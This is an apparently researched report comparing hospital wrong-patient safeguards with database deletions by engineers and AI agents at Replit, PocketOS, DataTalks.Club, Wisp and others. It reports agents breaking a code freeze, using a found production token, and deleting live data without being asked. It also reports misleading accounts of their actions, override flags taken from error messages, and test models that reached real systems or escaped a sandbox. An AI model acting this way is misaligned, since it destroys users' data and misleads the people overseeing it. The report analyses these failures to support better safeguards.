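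Nobody assigned the photographs at random, so something else about the photographed patients might explain part of this. The most obvious difference is that the sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph. Clinicians also made fewer errors with them, so the unadjusted comparison probably understates the benefit. The overall error rate was also flat until the hospital began a campaign to photograph more patients, then started to fall. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds in a children's hospital system, again without randomisation. Weatherford and colleagues also cite a simulation in which clinicians recognised errors sooner when records had photographs. The revised guide now rates its advice to display photographs as strong.

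This is encouraging for engineers who want systems to look different, but a photograph identifies one patient, while a red prompt marks every production server the same way, including the two that GitLab's engineer confused.

Hospitals commonly gave newborns temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". In a 50-bed intensive care unit, Adelman and colleagues replaced these with names built from the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson" and "Brendagirl Johnson". The odds of a near-miss order for the wrong baby fell by 36%, according to Columbia University. This was a before-and-after study in one unit, but the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required distinct names for newborns since January 2019. Servers called `db1` and `db2` have much the same defect, and could be given more distinct names, such as `heron` and `walnut`, at no cost.

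Hospitals also have literal wrong-environment errors, because they keep test and training copies of their records systems. The 2016 guide told them to make these copies look clearly different from the live system, and to give any test patients in the live system unmistakable names. Weatherford and colleagues did not review the evidence for either rule because, they explain, both had moved to a separate guide. None of the trials described here tested either rule.

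### How far the results apply to deletions

The hospital figures describe errors that clinicians caught within 10 minutes. The GitLab engineer noticed his mistake within a second or two and still lost the database. Safeguards that work after the mistake therefore help much less with deletions. But retyping and photographs can also stop an error before the clinician places the order, and that part of their effect should carry over to deletions.

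A more troublesome difference is that a clinician in the wrong record can see whose record it is by glancing at the name on the screen. Engineers misled by an old setting or a changed default may have nothing on the screen that shows which system they are using. The hospital results are therefore a reasonable guide to mistakes between two open windows, but a poor one to accidents like those at DigitalOcean and Cambridge. No hospital trial has measured how well a confirmation catches errors of that kind.

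People also get used to prompts. Salmasian and colleagues preferred photographs partly because of "alert fatigue", in which clinicians pay less attention to warnings the more of them they see. In the Bronx, retyping added 6.2 seconds to an ordering session at first and 4.0 seconds for practised users, who may have just typed faster or may have stopped looking at the patient's name. Adelman's trial ran for about six months and the Bronx pilot for eight weeks, which is too short to show whether the benefit lasts for years. Nurses have also found ways round a physical check, by scanning a copy of a patient's barcoded wristband away from the bedside. An engineer who pastes a database's name into a saved command bypasses a check in a very similar way.

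How often a prompt appears therefore matters a lot. Clinicians saw the retyping check every time they began a set of orders. A developer who resets a test database several times a day would see a confirmation nearly as often and would soon answer it without reading it. If the prompt appears only for production, most engineers will see it a few times a year and should keep noticing it. This works only if the tool can reliably distinguish production from test, and a misconfigured tool sometimes cannot.

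Production databases are rarely deleted, so checking each deletion would also take little time overall. In the five New York emergency departments, physicians spent 1.5 hours on the prompts for every error they avoided, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and clinicians would have caught many of those errors anyway. A check before deleting a production database would take a few seconds and might prevent an 18-hour outage and the loss of customers' data. Even a check that stops only 40% of such errors is easily worth adding, though not as a replacement for backups.

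The nearest computing equivalent of the hospital check is molly-guard, the Linux program that prompts for a machine's name before a remote shutdown. According to its Debian *Package* page, molly-guard runs a set of scripts, one of which prompts for the name, and passes the command on only if all of them succeed.

This design avoids much of the habituation problem, because administrators rarely shut down a server remotely. Launchpad's *Binary package “molly-guard” in ubuntu trusty*, describing an older version, adds that commands from a script or from the machine's own keyboard go straight through. This avoids pointless prompts, but a script with the wrong address runs unchecked. Molly-guard also doesn't cover deletions, so it would not have stopped GitLab's `rm` on `db1`. A team could use the same design for the few commands that wipe a database, and one of its scripts could be the standby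 check that Riggs proposed after GitLab's outage. Unlike even the best hospital prompts, that check would not depend on the operator's attention.

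## Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026: agents that deleted live data

The two best known deletions by AI agents happened during development work for small companies. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a service for building and hosting software, wiped a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying the service. In April 2026 another agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. Nobody had asked either agent to delete anything. Replit gave each application only one database, so development work ran directly on live data. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but its agent found a credential that also worked on production.

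### Replit: one database for everything

Replit's customers describe a program in ordinary language, and an agent writes, tests and publishes it. This is called "vibe coding". Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, posted daily on X about building an application this way. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the first serious trouble to 17 July, his eighth day, when he complained that the agent had covered up faults with invented data and false reports. The next day he found that the database was gone. It had held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to his company's account, *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the application was a demonstration but the data was real.

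Lemkin's standing instructions to the agent, in a file called `replit.md`, forbade changes without explicit permission and required it to show each proposed change first. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the program. He says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters, but it is unclear what they covered. SaaStr connects them with the freeze, while The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes him on them just after mentioning 4,000 records of fictional people that the agent had created. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Lemkin did not publish his prompts or the full sequence of events.

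The freeze existed only as text in the model's input. The agent could still change the database during the freeze because Replit had no setting to prevent it. On 20 July Lemkin tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it almost at once.

In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent says it ran `npm run db:push`. Programmers define such commands separately for each project, but one with this name usually runs a development migration, like the one that probably emptied Resend's database. The agent said it ran the command because the database "appeared empty". If the records were already missing, the command could not have destroyed them. Either an earlier step had removed them or the agent's queries returned nothing for some other reason, and the published screenshots do not show which.

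Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). His wording suggests two databases, but Replit used a single one for preview, testing and production. The only documented false belief about the target is Lemkin's. SaaStr admits that it had never imagined that these uses shared a database. The agent could not have picked the wrong database because there was only one, so the case falls outside the strict definition of a wrong-environment error. A warning before each change to production would have helped little, since it would have appeared at every change during development.

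The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. Replit's quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes, The Stack notes. Masad explained that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. Lemkin later said that he should have challenged what the agent told him, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

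### What Replit changed

Replit was already working on separate development and production databases when the deletion happened. In *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, a thread on Replit's user forum, someone running an online game asked for a safe place to develop new features. Another user replied that a Replit employee was testing this split, and linked to the employee's post of 2 July 2025, more than two weeks before Lemkin lost his data.

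After the deletion, which Masad called "unacceptable", Replit began giving applications separate databases automatically. Masad also promised staging environments and a mode in which the agent only discusses plans. On 1 August Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the company's documentation, and released a new database page meant to make development and production easier to tell apart.

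The new page confused some users. In *Development Database?*, another forum thread, a user describes finding that label on a database that held live data, with no production database listed. Someone explained that Replit had changed the page first and would move existing applications to two databases later. Until then, anyone who trusted the label could have emptied a live database, thinking it was a test copy.

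According to Replit's documentation page *Development and production*, each application now has separate development and production databases. The agent can change only the development database and reads production data through a replica. Programs get the database address from the variable `DATABASE_URL`, which holds the development address in the agent's sessions and the production address in the published application. This separation protects the data far better than the rules in `replit.md` did, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

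Production data can still be damaged. When a user publishes a new version, Replit applies the development database's structural changes to production, so a column the agent removed in development can also disappear from the live data. Replit flags such changes, lets the user test them on a copy of production, and waits for approval. An application may also use another company's database, but in its documentation Replit promises protection only for the production database it manages.

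Environment variables can also mislead an agent. In a development session, `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT` may be set to `production`, because it describes Replit's platform and not the user's application. An agent that relied on it there would wrongly conclude that it was working in production.

### PocketOS: from a staging task to the production disk

The fullest account of the second deletion comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post he wrote about 30 hours afterwards. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent ran in Cursor, a program for writing code, and used Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. PocketOS kept its systems with Railway, a hosting company. Crane describes these steps:

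1. While working on a routine task in staging, the agent met a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a disk on Railway that holds a database's files.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. It sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the token and the volume's identifier.
5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database and its backups. This took nine seconds.

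Neither Crane nor Railway explains why deleting a disk might fix a credential mismatch. Many packaged databases set their password only when they first start on an empty disk. If somebody later changes the password in the settings, it no longer matches the one in the database, and developers often clear the disk and start again. This is an ordinary repair for a staging database with no data worth keeping. The agent may have been attempting it, in which case the action was suitable for staging but was applied to the wrong target.

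The request did not name an environment. It identified the volume by an identifier beginning `3d2c42fb`, and the token determined whether Railway would accept the request. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether environments shared the identifier. The agent may have used the production volume's identifier instead of the staging one, or a single identifier may have covered the volume in both environments. Railway says only that the agent deleted a production volume. The agent most likely mistook the environment, because its task was in staging, but its own explanation is the only direct evidence of what it took the volume for.

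### A token that worked on every environment

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web addresses for its services. Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes, and says he would never have stored it if he had known. He wrote that Railway had no way to limit a token to particular operations, environments or resources, so every token in effect gave administrator access.

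Railway disputes part of this. Its reply, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists several kinds of access. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment. Third-party applications can instead get specific permissions from a user. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token creation process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

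A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, since Railway would have refused the request. But PocketOS needed this token to manage web addresses, which a company needs mainly for its live service. A token limited to production would have suited that job but might still have let the agent delete the production volume, because the limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. Crane was therefore wrong that narrower tokens did not exist, but he had a good point about operations, since a token that could only change web addresses could not have deleted the volume.

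At DigitalOcean, an engineer had supplied the production credentials by mistake. The PocketOS agent lacked a credential and searched for one, which none of the engineers in the earlier cases did. Keeping production keys out of an agent's configuration is not enough if the agent can search the rest of the machine for them.

### Backups on the same disk, and how much PocketOS lost

Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, and Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS's backups may have worked until the agent's request deleted them along with the data, unlike GitLab's, which the company discovered in 2017 had never worked. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

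The next day was a Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Newer customers were missing from PocketOS's database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

Press accounts of the loss conflict mainly because they date from different days. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported, like Crane, that months of data were gone. Railway then recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of its data back. A later Tom's Hardware report, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, confirms the recovery. Accounts of three months of permanently lost bookings are out of date, though the incident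 did disrupt the rental businesses.

According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, whether or not the customer has set up backups. This explains how the data could be recovered even though the agent's request had made PocketOS's own backups appear unavailable. But for more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Meanwhile, he had put the three-month-old copy into use because he knew of no better one.

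Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API, which programs use to send Railway instructions, took effect immediately. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both and delays the deletion of backups. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the delay would have saved his data. Abdelwahab's claim that "this issue can't happen moving forward" is fair for deleted volumes if somebody notices the deletion within two days. It does not cover other damage an agent could do with an account-wide token, such as changing the data inside a database.

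### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane and much of the press paid a lot of attention to the agent's written explanation, as they had to the one in Lemkin's screenshots. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed, called its action "a catastrophic error in judgment", and wrote that it had "panicked". When Crane asked his agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of verifying, run a destructive command that nobody had requested, and not read Railway's documentation.

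A model writes an explanation from its input, which does not include a record of the calculations that led it to produce a particular command. If the program around the model kept notes that the model wrote before acting, the explanation can draw on those. Otherwise, the model suggests a plausible reason much as a stranger reading the log would. The question can also shape the reply. Lemkin had already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze in his question, so the agent's agreement added little information.

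The log records whether anyone asked for a deletion and whether the agent opened the documentation first, and it is better evidence on both points than the agent's later explanation. But it can't confirm that the agent "guessed" that only staging would be affected, unless the agent wrote something similar before acting. The guess fits the staging task, but it is also what most readers would suppose, so a model might well offer it whether or not it was true. The claim that the agent "panicked" has even less support, since apologies for hasty actions often contain the word and nothing else in Lemkin's screenshots supports it.

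In the same exchange, the Replit agent was also wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data, which was easy to check. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises readers to take parts of the PocketOS story "with a grain of salt" because they come from the chatbot.

The PocketOS agent admitted that it had broken its rules, but the rule it quoted in full did not prohibit what it did. That rule prohibits destructive commands in git, the program that stores versions of code, unless the user requests them. The agent had instead sent a hosting company a request to delete a disk. Extending the rule to cover that request was sensible. Its rule against guessing fits the deletion better, but only if the agent did guess.

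People also misremember why they did things, and Peterse may have done so in his account of the evening at GitLab. But he could report what he had expected to find in the directory, and colleagues could compare this with what he had said in the chat before the deletion. For the agents, the nearest equivalent is the full log up to the deletion, which neither Lemkin nor Crane published. PocketOS's log would show where the agent found the volume's identifier and whether an environment's name appeared next to it. Researchers could also restart the model many times from just before the deletion, with the volume clearly labelled as production. If the model no longer deleted the volume, that would be much better evidence of a mix-up than anything it wrote afterwards.

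### Model, tool, platform or customer

Replit supplied the agent, the database and the hosting, and Masad accepted that the deletion should not have been possible. The argument was mostly about how much blame Lemkin shared. The Stack suggested that he should have read the documentation before believing that a rollback was impossible, and called "production" a grand word for a quickly built pet project. In Lemkin's defence, Replit sold its service to people who were not programmers, who have little reason to suspect that testing a program will touch its live data.

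PocketOS used an agent from Cursor, hosting from Railway and a model from Anthropic. Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. He quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy production environments, but they did not stop the deletion request. The agent sent it with `curl`, a general program for making web requests, so a safeguard that looks for well-known dangerous commands would have missed the deletion unless it also checked the contents of the request. Crane had written safety rules for the project and was using Anthropic's flagship model, which rules out the objection that he should have bought a better one. He concludes that written instructions to a model are only advice, and the failure of Lemkin's code freeze supports this.

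PocketOS seems not to have chosen to let the agent work on production, though several accounts blame it for doing so. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says the company was using the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment, and Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* refers to a decision to give the agent access to production. But Crane's post describes a staging task and a token whose power he did not know about, and Abdelwahab, who had reason to point out any such decision, says only that the agent found the token on the user's machine. PocketOS was at fault for running the agent where it could read a file containing a production token, and for having no recent backup outside Railway.

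Abdelwahab accepts some of the blame on Railway's behalf but also partly blames how agents work. He writes that a human knows production and staging mean different things, while an agent often does not. The engineers at Cambridge and the British government's digital service knew the difference and still reached the wrong system. An agent that understands both words can fail in the same way if its input does not show which environment an identifier belongs to.

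The model's share of the responsibility is harder to assess, and Crane left that question for a later post. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget after the Replit deletion that unreliability was a problem with all models and all agent vendors. The PocketOS agent used a credential from an unrelated file and deleted a disk, though nobody had requested either step. It would have done no harm if it had stopped to ask before either one, but customers cannot be sure in advance that an agent will stop. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that companies should not rely on AI guardrails alone and should apply the controls that professional developers already know. The main remedies at Replit and Railway, separate databases and a delay before deletion, are controls of that kind, and they protect the data whatever the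 agent's reasons for acting.

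## Agents that gave routine tools the wrong database or state file

PocketOS's agent deleted a disk with a request it had written itself. In other 2026 incidents, agents ran Terraform and Prisma, two everyday programming tools. The tools worked as documented, but the agents gave them the wrong file or address. In February an agent using Terraform removed the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs online data courses. In July another agent gave Prisma the address of a live database to use as scratch space, and Prisma emptied it.

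### What Terraform's state file does

Terraform, which GitLab uses to replace broken replicas, also creates networks and databases from a written configuration. It records what it has created in a state file. For example, if a shop's configuration describes a database called `orders`, then once Terraform has created it, the state file pairs that name with the identifier the cloud provider assigned, such as `db-5QX`.

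Three commands depend on this pairing. `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the state file and the running systems, and prints the changes needed to make them match. `terraform apply` carries out those changes. `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file. It normally lists what it will delete and waits for the operator to type "yes", but the auto-approve option skips the confirmation.

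If the state file is missing, `terraform plan` proposes to create the `orders` database even though it is already running. If the file is old and describes other systems, `terraform destroy` deletes those systems. The command doesn't include a target, so an operator who doesn't know which state file is in place can't know what it will delete.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

The facts of this incident come only from the owner, Alexey Grigorev. His post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, which he published as alexeyondata, quotes a few of the agent's messages but not its full log. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* retells his post without independently confirming it.

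Grigorev was moving a second website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud, where he already had a Terraform setup for his course platform. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He was working with Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets its models edit files and run commands. The agent advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

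At about 10 PM on 26 February, Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. He had recently changed computers and assumed that the state file was in shared storage, but it was still on the old computer. Terraform therefore began to create a second copy of the existing infrastructure. The long list of new resources looked wrong to him, so he asked the agent about it and cancelled the command, but by then Terraform had created some duplicates.

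Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. While it worked, he fetched the archived Terraform folder, including the old state file, from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. When the agent unpacked the archive, the old state file replaced the new one, and Grigorev did not notice.

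The agent then reported that it could not finish the cleanup that way and said it would run `terraform destroy`, which it called "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev thought this was logical and did not stop it. The command would have removed the duplicates if it had run with the new state file, but it ran with the old one and removed the platform's database, private network, load balancers and the cluster that ran its programs. He learned this only when he opened the course platform and found it down.

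The agent's reason for using Terraform was sound as long as the state file listed the duplicates. Grigorev says he still believed they were cleaning up only the new resources, so for him this was a wrong-environment error. The agent's message suggests that it had the same false belief, but only the full log could show whether it ever compared the two files. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so it had more opportunity than Grigorev to notice the change.

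According to Grigorev's timeline, the destructive command ran with auto-approve, so nobody had to read the list of what it would delete. The list might have helped less than expected, because the duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals and would have had the same names in Terraform, with different identifiers. The length of the list would have been a more useful clue. Grigorev had cancelled the first command before it created everything, so a list of only the duplicates would have been shorter than one of the full system.

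### How the data came back, and what the owner changed

Grigorev expected to restore the snapshot that Amazon had made at 2 AM that day, but Amazon's console showed no snapshots. The event log recorded that one had existed, but the entry did not lead to the snapshot. Amazon's support staff confirmed that the deletion request had covered the automatic snapshots as well as the database.

Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill, and support replied about 40 minutes after his new request. The staff found a snapshot that he could not see. After a phone call and an internal escalation, Amazon restored it about a day after the deletion. One table of students' answers had 1,943,200 rows. If this was the 2 AM snapshot, anything students submitted in the following 21 hours would be missing, but alexeyondata mentions no such loss.

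He blames himself more than the agent. He had let it run the plan, apply and destroy steps without reading each plan. He had also never tested a full restore and had left the database easy to delete. He now lets the agent only write Terraform plans, and he reviews them and runs every command himself.

Grigorev also turned on deletion protection, both in Terraform's configuration and in Amazon's own settings. Amazon then rejects requests to delete the database, whichever state file Terraform is using. Of his changes, this one would most directly have saved the data, because the check applies to the database itself, whatever the operator believes. Grigorev notes that anyone with the right access can switch the protection off from the command line, and an agent with his access could do so too.

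Moving the state file to shared storage removes the cause of the duplicates, but if a correct state file covers two sites, one `terraform destroy` command can still remove both. He is considering a separate Amazon account for production before AI Shipping Labs launches.

Grigorev also created backups that Terraform does not manage, and automated a nightly restore test like the ones GitHub runs. At about 3 AM a program builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query on it. It then stops the copy and keeps it until the next night's is ready, so that he has a recent replacement for production. During the recovery, he had created a temporary empty database while he waited, and later had to remove it without deleting the restored one by mistake.

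### Why Prisma empties its shadow database

Prisma is a set of tools that programs written in JavaScript or TypeScript use to work with databases. Each of its migrations is a file of commands, and a project may have dozens. To find out what structure they add up to, Prisma replays them in a scratch copy called the shadow database. Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes the process, which in outline is:

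1. Prisma creates an empty shadow database, or empties the one that the programmer has specified.
2. It runs all the project's migrations there, from the first to the last.
3. It reads the resulting structure.
4. It compares this with another structure, usually that of the development database, and reports the differences.

Prisma normally creates and deletes the shadow database automatically. Some cloud hosts do not let programs create databases, so the programmer has to set one up and give Prisma its address. The project's settings then contain the addresses of both the real database and the one that Prisma empties. The manual warns against using the same address for both because "that might delete all the data in your database".

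The same thing can happen when a programmer only wants to compare two database schemas. The command `prisma migrate diff` prints their differences, and it needs a shadow database if either schema is given as a folder of migrations. It changes neither schema if the shadow database's address is right.

### Twenty-two tables in July 2026

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the best known of these accidents to 28 July 2026. A developer had given Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, access to a personal project's live PostgreSQL database, hosted by Supabase. The original source is the developer's Reddit post, which the other accounts retell.

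The fullest of these accounts is Antipov's (2026) Russian news article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database has been destroyed. I am to blame"), whose title quotes the agent. The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and had allowed the agent to run commands and repair the database's structure without supervision. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the production address as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied production and began to rebuild it from the project's migrations folder. A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then reported what had happened.

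The reset affected all 22 tables, whose contents included nearly 130 entries on software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared because the migrations folder was out of date and had no instructions for creating them. Replaying an outdated folder would have this effect, so their disappearance supports the reported cause. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

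Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. But the developer had connected the agent directly to production, so it may have identified the database correctly but missed that Prisma empties any database it uses as a shadow database. The published accounts do not settle which happened.

### A command that the agent took for read-only

The log from a very similar accident does show what the agent believed. Wisp, which sells blogging software, lost its production database to an agent in Claude Code, on a date that it does not give. The agent was working in a throwaway copy of the project on a developer's machine. That copy contained a settings file with the production database's owner credentials, left over from an earlier debugging session. Unlike PocketOS's agent, this one did not search for a credential, since the address was already in its environment. It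 ran:

`prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations --to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"`

Claude Code saves a transcript of every session, and Wisp searched nearly 2,000 of them for destructive Prisma commands. Seconds before running the destructive command in this case, the agent wrote "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it wrote that production was "completely healthy" and that it had changed nothing.

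These notes are better evidence than the explanations at Replit and PocketOS, because the agent wrote the first of them before the deletion and without a leading question. The first new user account in the empty database dates from 72 seconds after the command, which also confirms the timing. PostgreSQL's records showed newly created tables and no mass deletion of rows, and one group of tables that Prisma did not manage had survived with months of data. Still, Wisp is the only source for all of this.

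The variable was called `PROD`, so the agent probably knew it was naming the production database. It was wrong about what the command would do. The command empties the database at an address meant for a scratch copy, and the agent put the production address there. Requiring the agent to type the database's name to confirm might not have stopped it, since it could have typed the name correctly. A warning that Prisma was about to empty that database would have had a better chance, because it would have contradicted what the agent had just written.

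The agent's conclusion afterwards was wrong, but may not have been careless. Prisma had rebuilt the tables, so the database's structure could have looked intact if the agent checked it. The agent would have had to count the rows to see that the data was gone.

Wisp points out in *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* that the word "diff" suggests a comparison. Its claim that the agent had no way to know that the environment mattered goes too far, given the variable's name and the warning in Prisma's manual. Wisp now gives its agents a read-only database user, as Resend decided to do for its staff, so PostgreSQL would reject a reset. It also told its agents in writing never to use a live database as the shadow, but that rule depends on the agent following it.

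People make the same error. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, posted on the support forum of Railway, PocketOS's host, azarapersi reports running `migrate diff` with the production address as the shadow database and losing every table of a business's live system, and does not mention an agent. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, bushmasterhtps (2026) describes the same kind of accident in May, in which about nine months of work records disappeared, but does not say who or what ran the command.

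Railway refused to restore either database because the customers had caused the loss, and neither had backups. It had recovered PocketOS's data in April, but that agent had deleted a whole disk, while these commands emptied databases that kept running. Railway told bushmasterhtps that it would not provide any internal snapshots after a user deleted data, which suggests that customers cannot rely on the help PocketOS got.

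### Error messages that name the override

The fourth report has the least detail. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, summarises issue 36183 in Claude Code's public repository. Someone asked an agent to change one field in a database schema. The settings file pointed to production, and the agent got a warning about the change and ended up dropping 87 tables. This account rests on one user's report, and Madden's summary omits the commands and what happened to the data.

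Madden blames the tools' error messages. A command that could destroy data normally asks for confirmation, but an agent often runs commands in a way that allows no reply. The tool then stops with an error message that includes the option for skipping confirmation, which gives an agent trying to make the command succeed a way to do so. Madden quotes one such message, "Use the `--accept-data-loss` flag to ignore the data loss warnings".

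This is a plausible explanation, though Madden does not show the agent's log. The message was written for a person who knows whether the data matters. A person can also get this wrong, as in Resend's migration, but an agent may have nothing in its input about what the database contains. The Rails check that blocks wiping a production database has the same weakness, because its error message includes the variable that turns it off.

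Prisma's earlier safeguard has this weakness too. Since August 2025, its command-line tool has tried to detect whether an agent is running it. Burk (2025) says in *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* that the tool then requires explicit permission before `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes a database. According to Sundarani (2026), in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md*, the refusal message tells the agent to stop, explain the danger to the user, and pass on the user's consent in a variable named `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION`. This is better than a message that only names a flag, because it tells the agent to ask first, but the agent can still set the variable without asking.

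The safeguard also applies to throwaway databases, where a reset is harmless, so users may get used to approving resets. Sundarani concedes that an agent can still delete tables through another program. Burk mentions only `migrate reset` as a covered command, but the command at Wisp and in the Opus 5 case was `migrate diff`.

### Prisma's marker and what it checks

Prisma removed the `--shadow-database-url` option from `migrate diff` in version 7, according to its reference page *diff*. The command that Wisp's agent ran would therefore fail in that version, although a project's settings could still contain the wrong shadow database address. Madden, writing two days after the Opus 5 incident, says that version 8 has no reset command and no shadow database, because it plans a migration by comparing two written descriptions of the database without connecting to any database.

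The remaining protection is a marker, a small record in each database that identifies the version of its structure. Prisma calculates a short code, or hash, from the written description of the structure, and any change to the structure gives a different code. Every migration records its starting and ending codes. Before changing anything, `db migrate` reads the marker and, according to Prisma's *Core concepts*, stops with an error if the code there does not appear in the project's migration history.

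Prisma's manual does not support Madden's claim that a wrong settings file or a wrong address will always stop a migration. Suppose an online shop's database has gone through versions A, B and C, and production is at B while staging is at C. An engineer has written a migration from C to D for staging. If the settings contain the production address by mistake, `db migrate` finds B in the marker, and B is in the history. According to Prisma's *The migration graph*, the command then runs whatever migrations lead from the marker to the target version, so it would take production from B through C to D.

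The check stops a migration from running on another application's database, or on one whose structure somebody changed without a migration. But the most likely wrong target is the project's own production database, which normally passes the check because its version is in the migration history. Rails stores a label in a production database that identifies it as production, but Prisma's marker does not record this.

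The check also misses later manual changes to the tables, because it reads only the marker. It treats a database that has tables but no marker as empty, so `db migrate` starts it from the first migration. Prisma tells users to register such a database before doing anything else with it.

Removing the reset command and the shadow database probably protects data better than the marker does, because nobody can give either of them the wrong address any more. A programmer can still use `db update`, which changes a database directly to match the written description. When no person is there to answer, it refuses any change that would destroy data and lists the affected items, unless it is run with `-y`. According to Madden, `-y` accepts only the deletions in the current plan, while the old options accepted whatever the command might destroy. That limits the damage, but an agent that adds `-y` without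 reading the list could still drop a production table.

This is all the vendor's description of its own product, and Madden reports no trials with agents. Projects on older versions keep the old behaviour until somebody upgrades them. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop a program that has the production credentials from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma proposes a service, not yet released in July 2026, that backs up databases hosted by Prisma before running migrations on them. An agent would then need only a token for the service, not the database's password. PocketOS's agent also had only a token for a hosting service, so the protection would depend on which operations Prisma's token allows.

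## Security tests in 2026 that reached real companies

Before releasing a new AI model, developers test how well it can break into computer systems. In several of these tests in 2026, models attacked real organisations instead of the invented ones in the exercise. Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July, Meta confirmed one in August, and Google confirmed three in September. Irregular, a security-testing firm in Tel Aviv, built the test environments for all of these cases. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the models escaped a secure environment while trying to cheat on a test, according to Fortune (2026), so that incident was not a simple confusion of test and reality.

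### A closed network that was open

Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant has to break into a machine and find secret information, the "flag", hidden there. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models ran without the filters that block hacking in its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The exercises were therefore safe only if the models could not reach real systems.

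According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines it used had a live connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither firm knew of the open connection until late July. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag.

One of the scenarios, described in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get data out of a production database. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and checked whether anyone was using it, but they missed a little-known website with that name. The instructions gave the model the simulated target's internal addresses, and in most runs the model kept to those addresses. In a handful of runs, models went to the real website instead.

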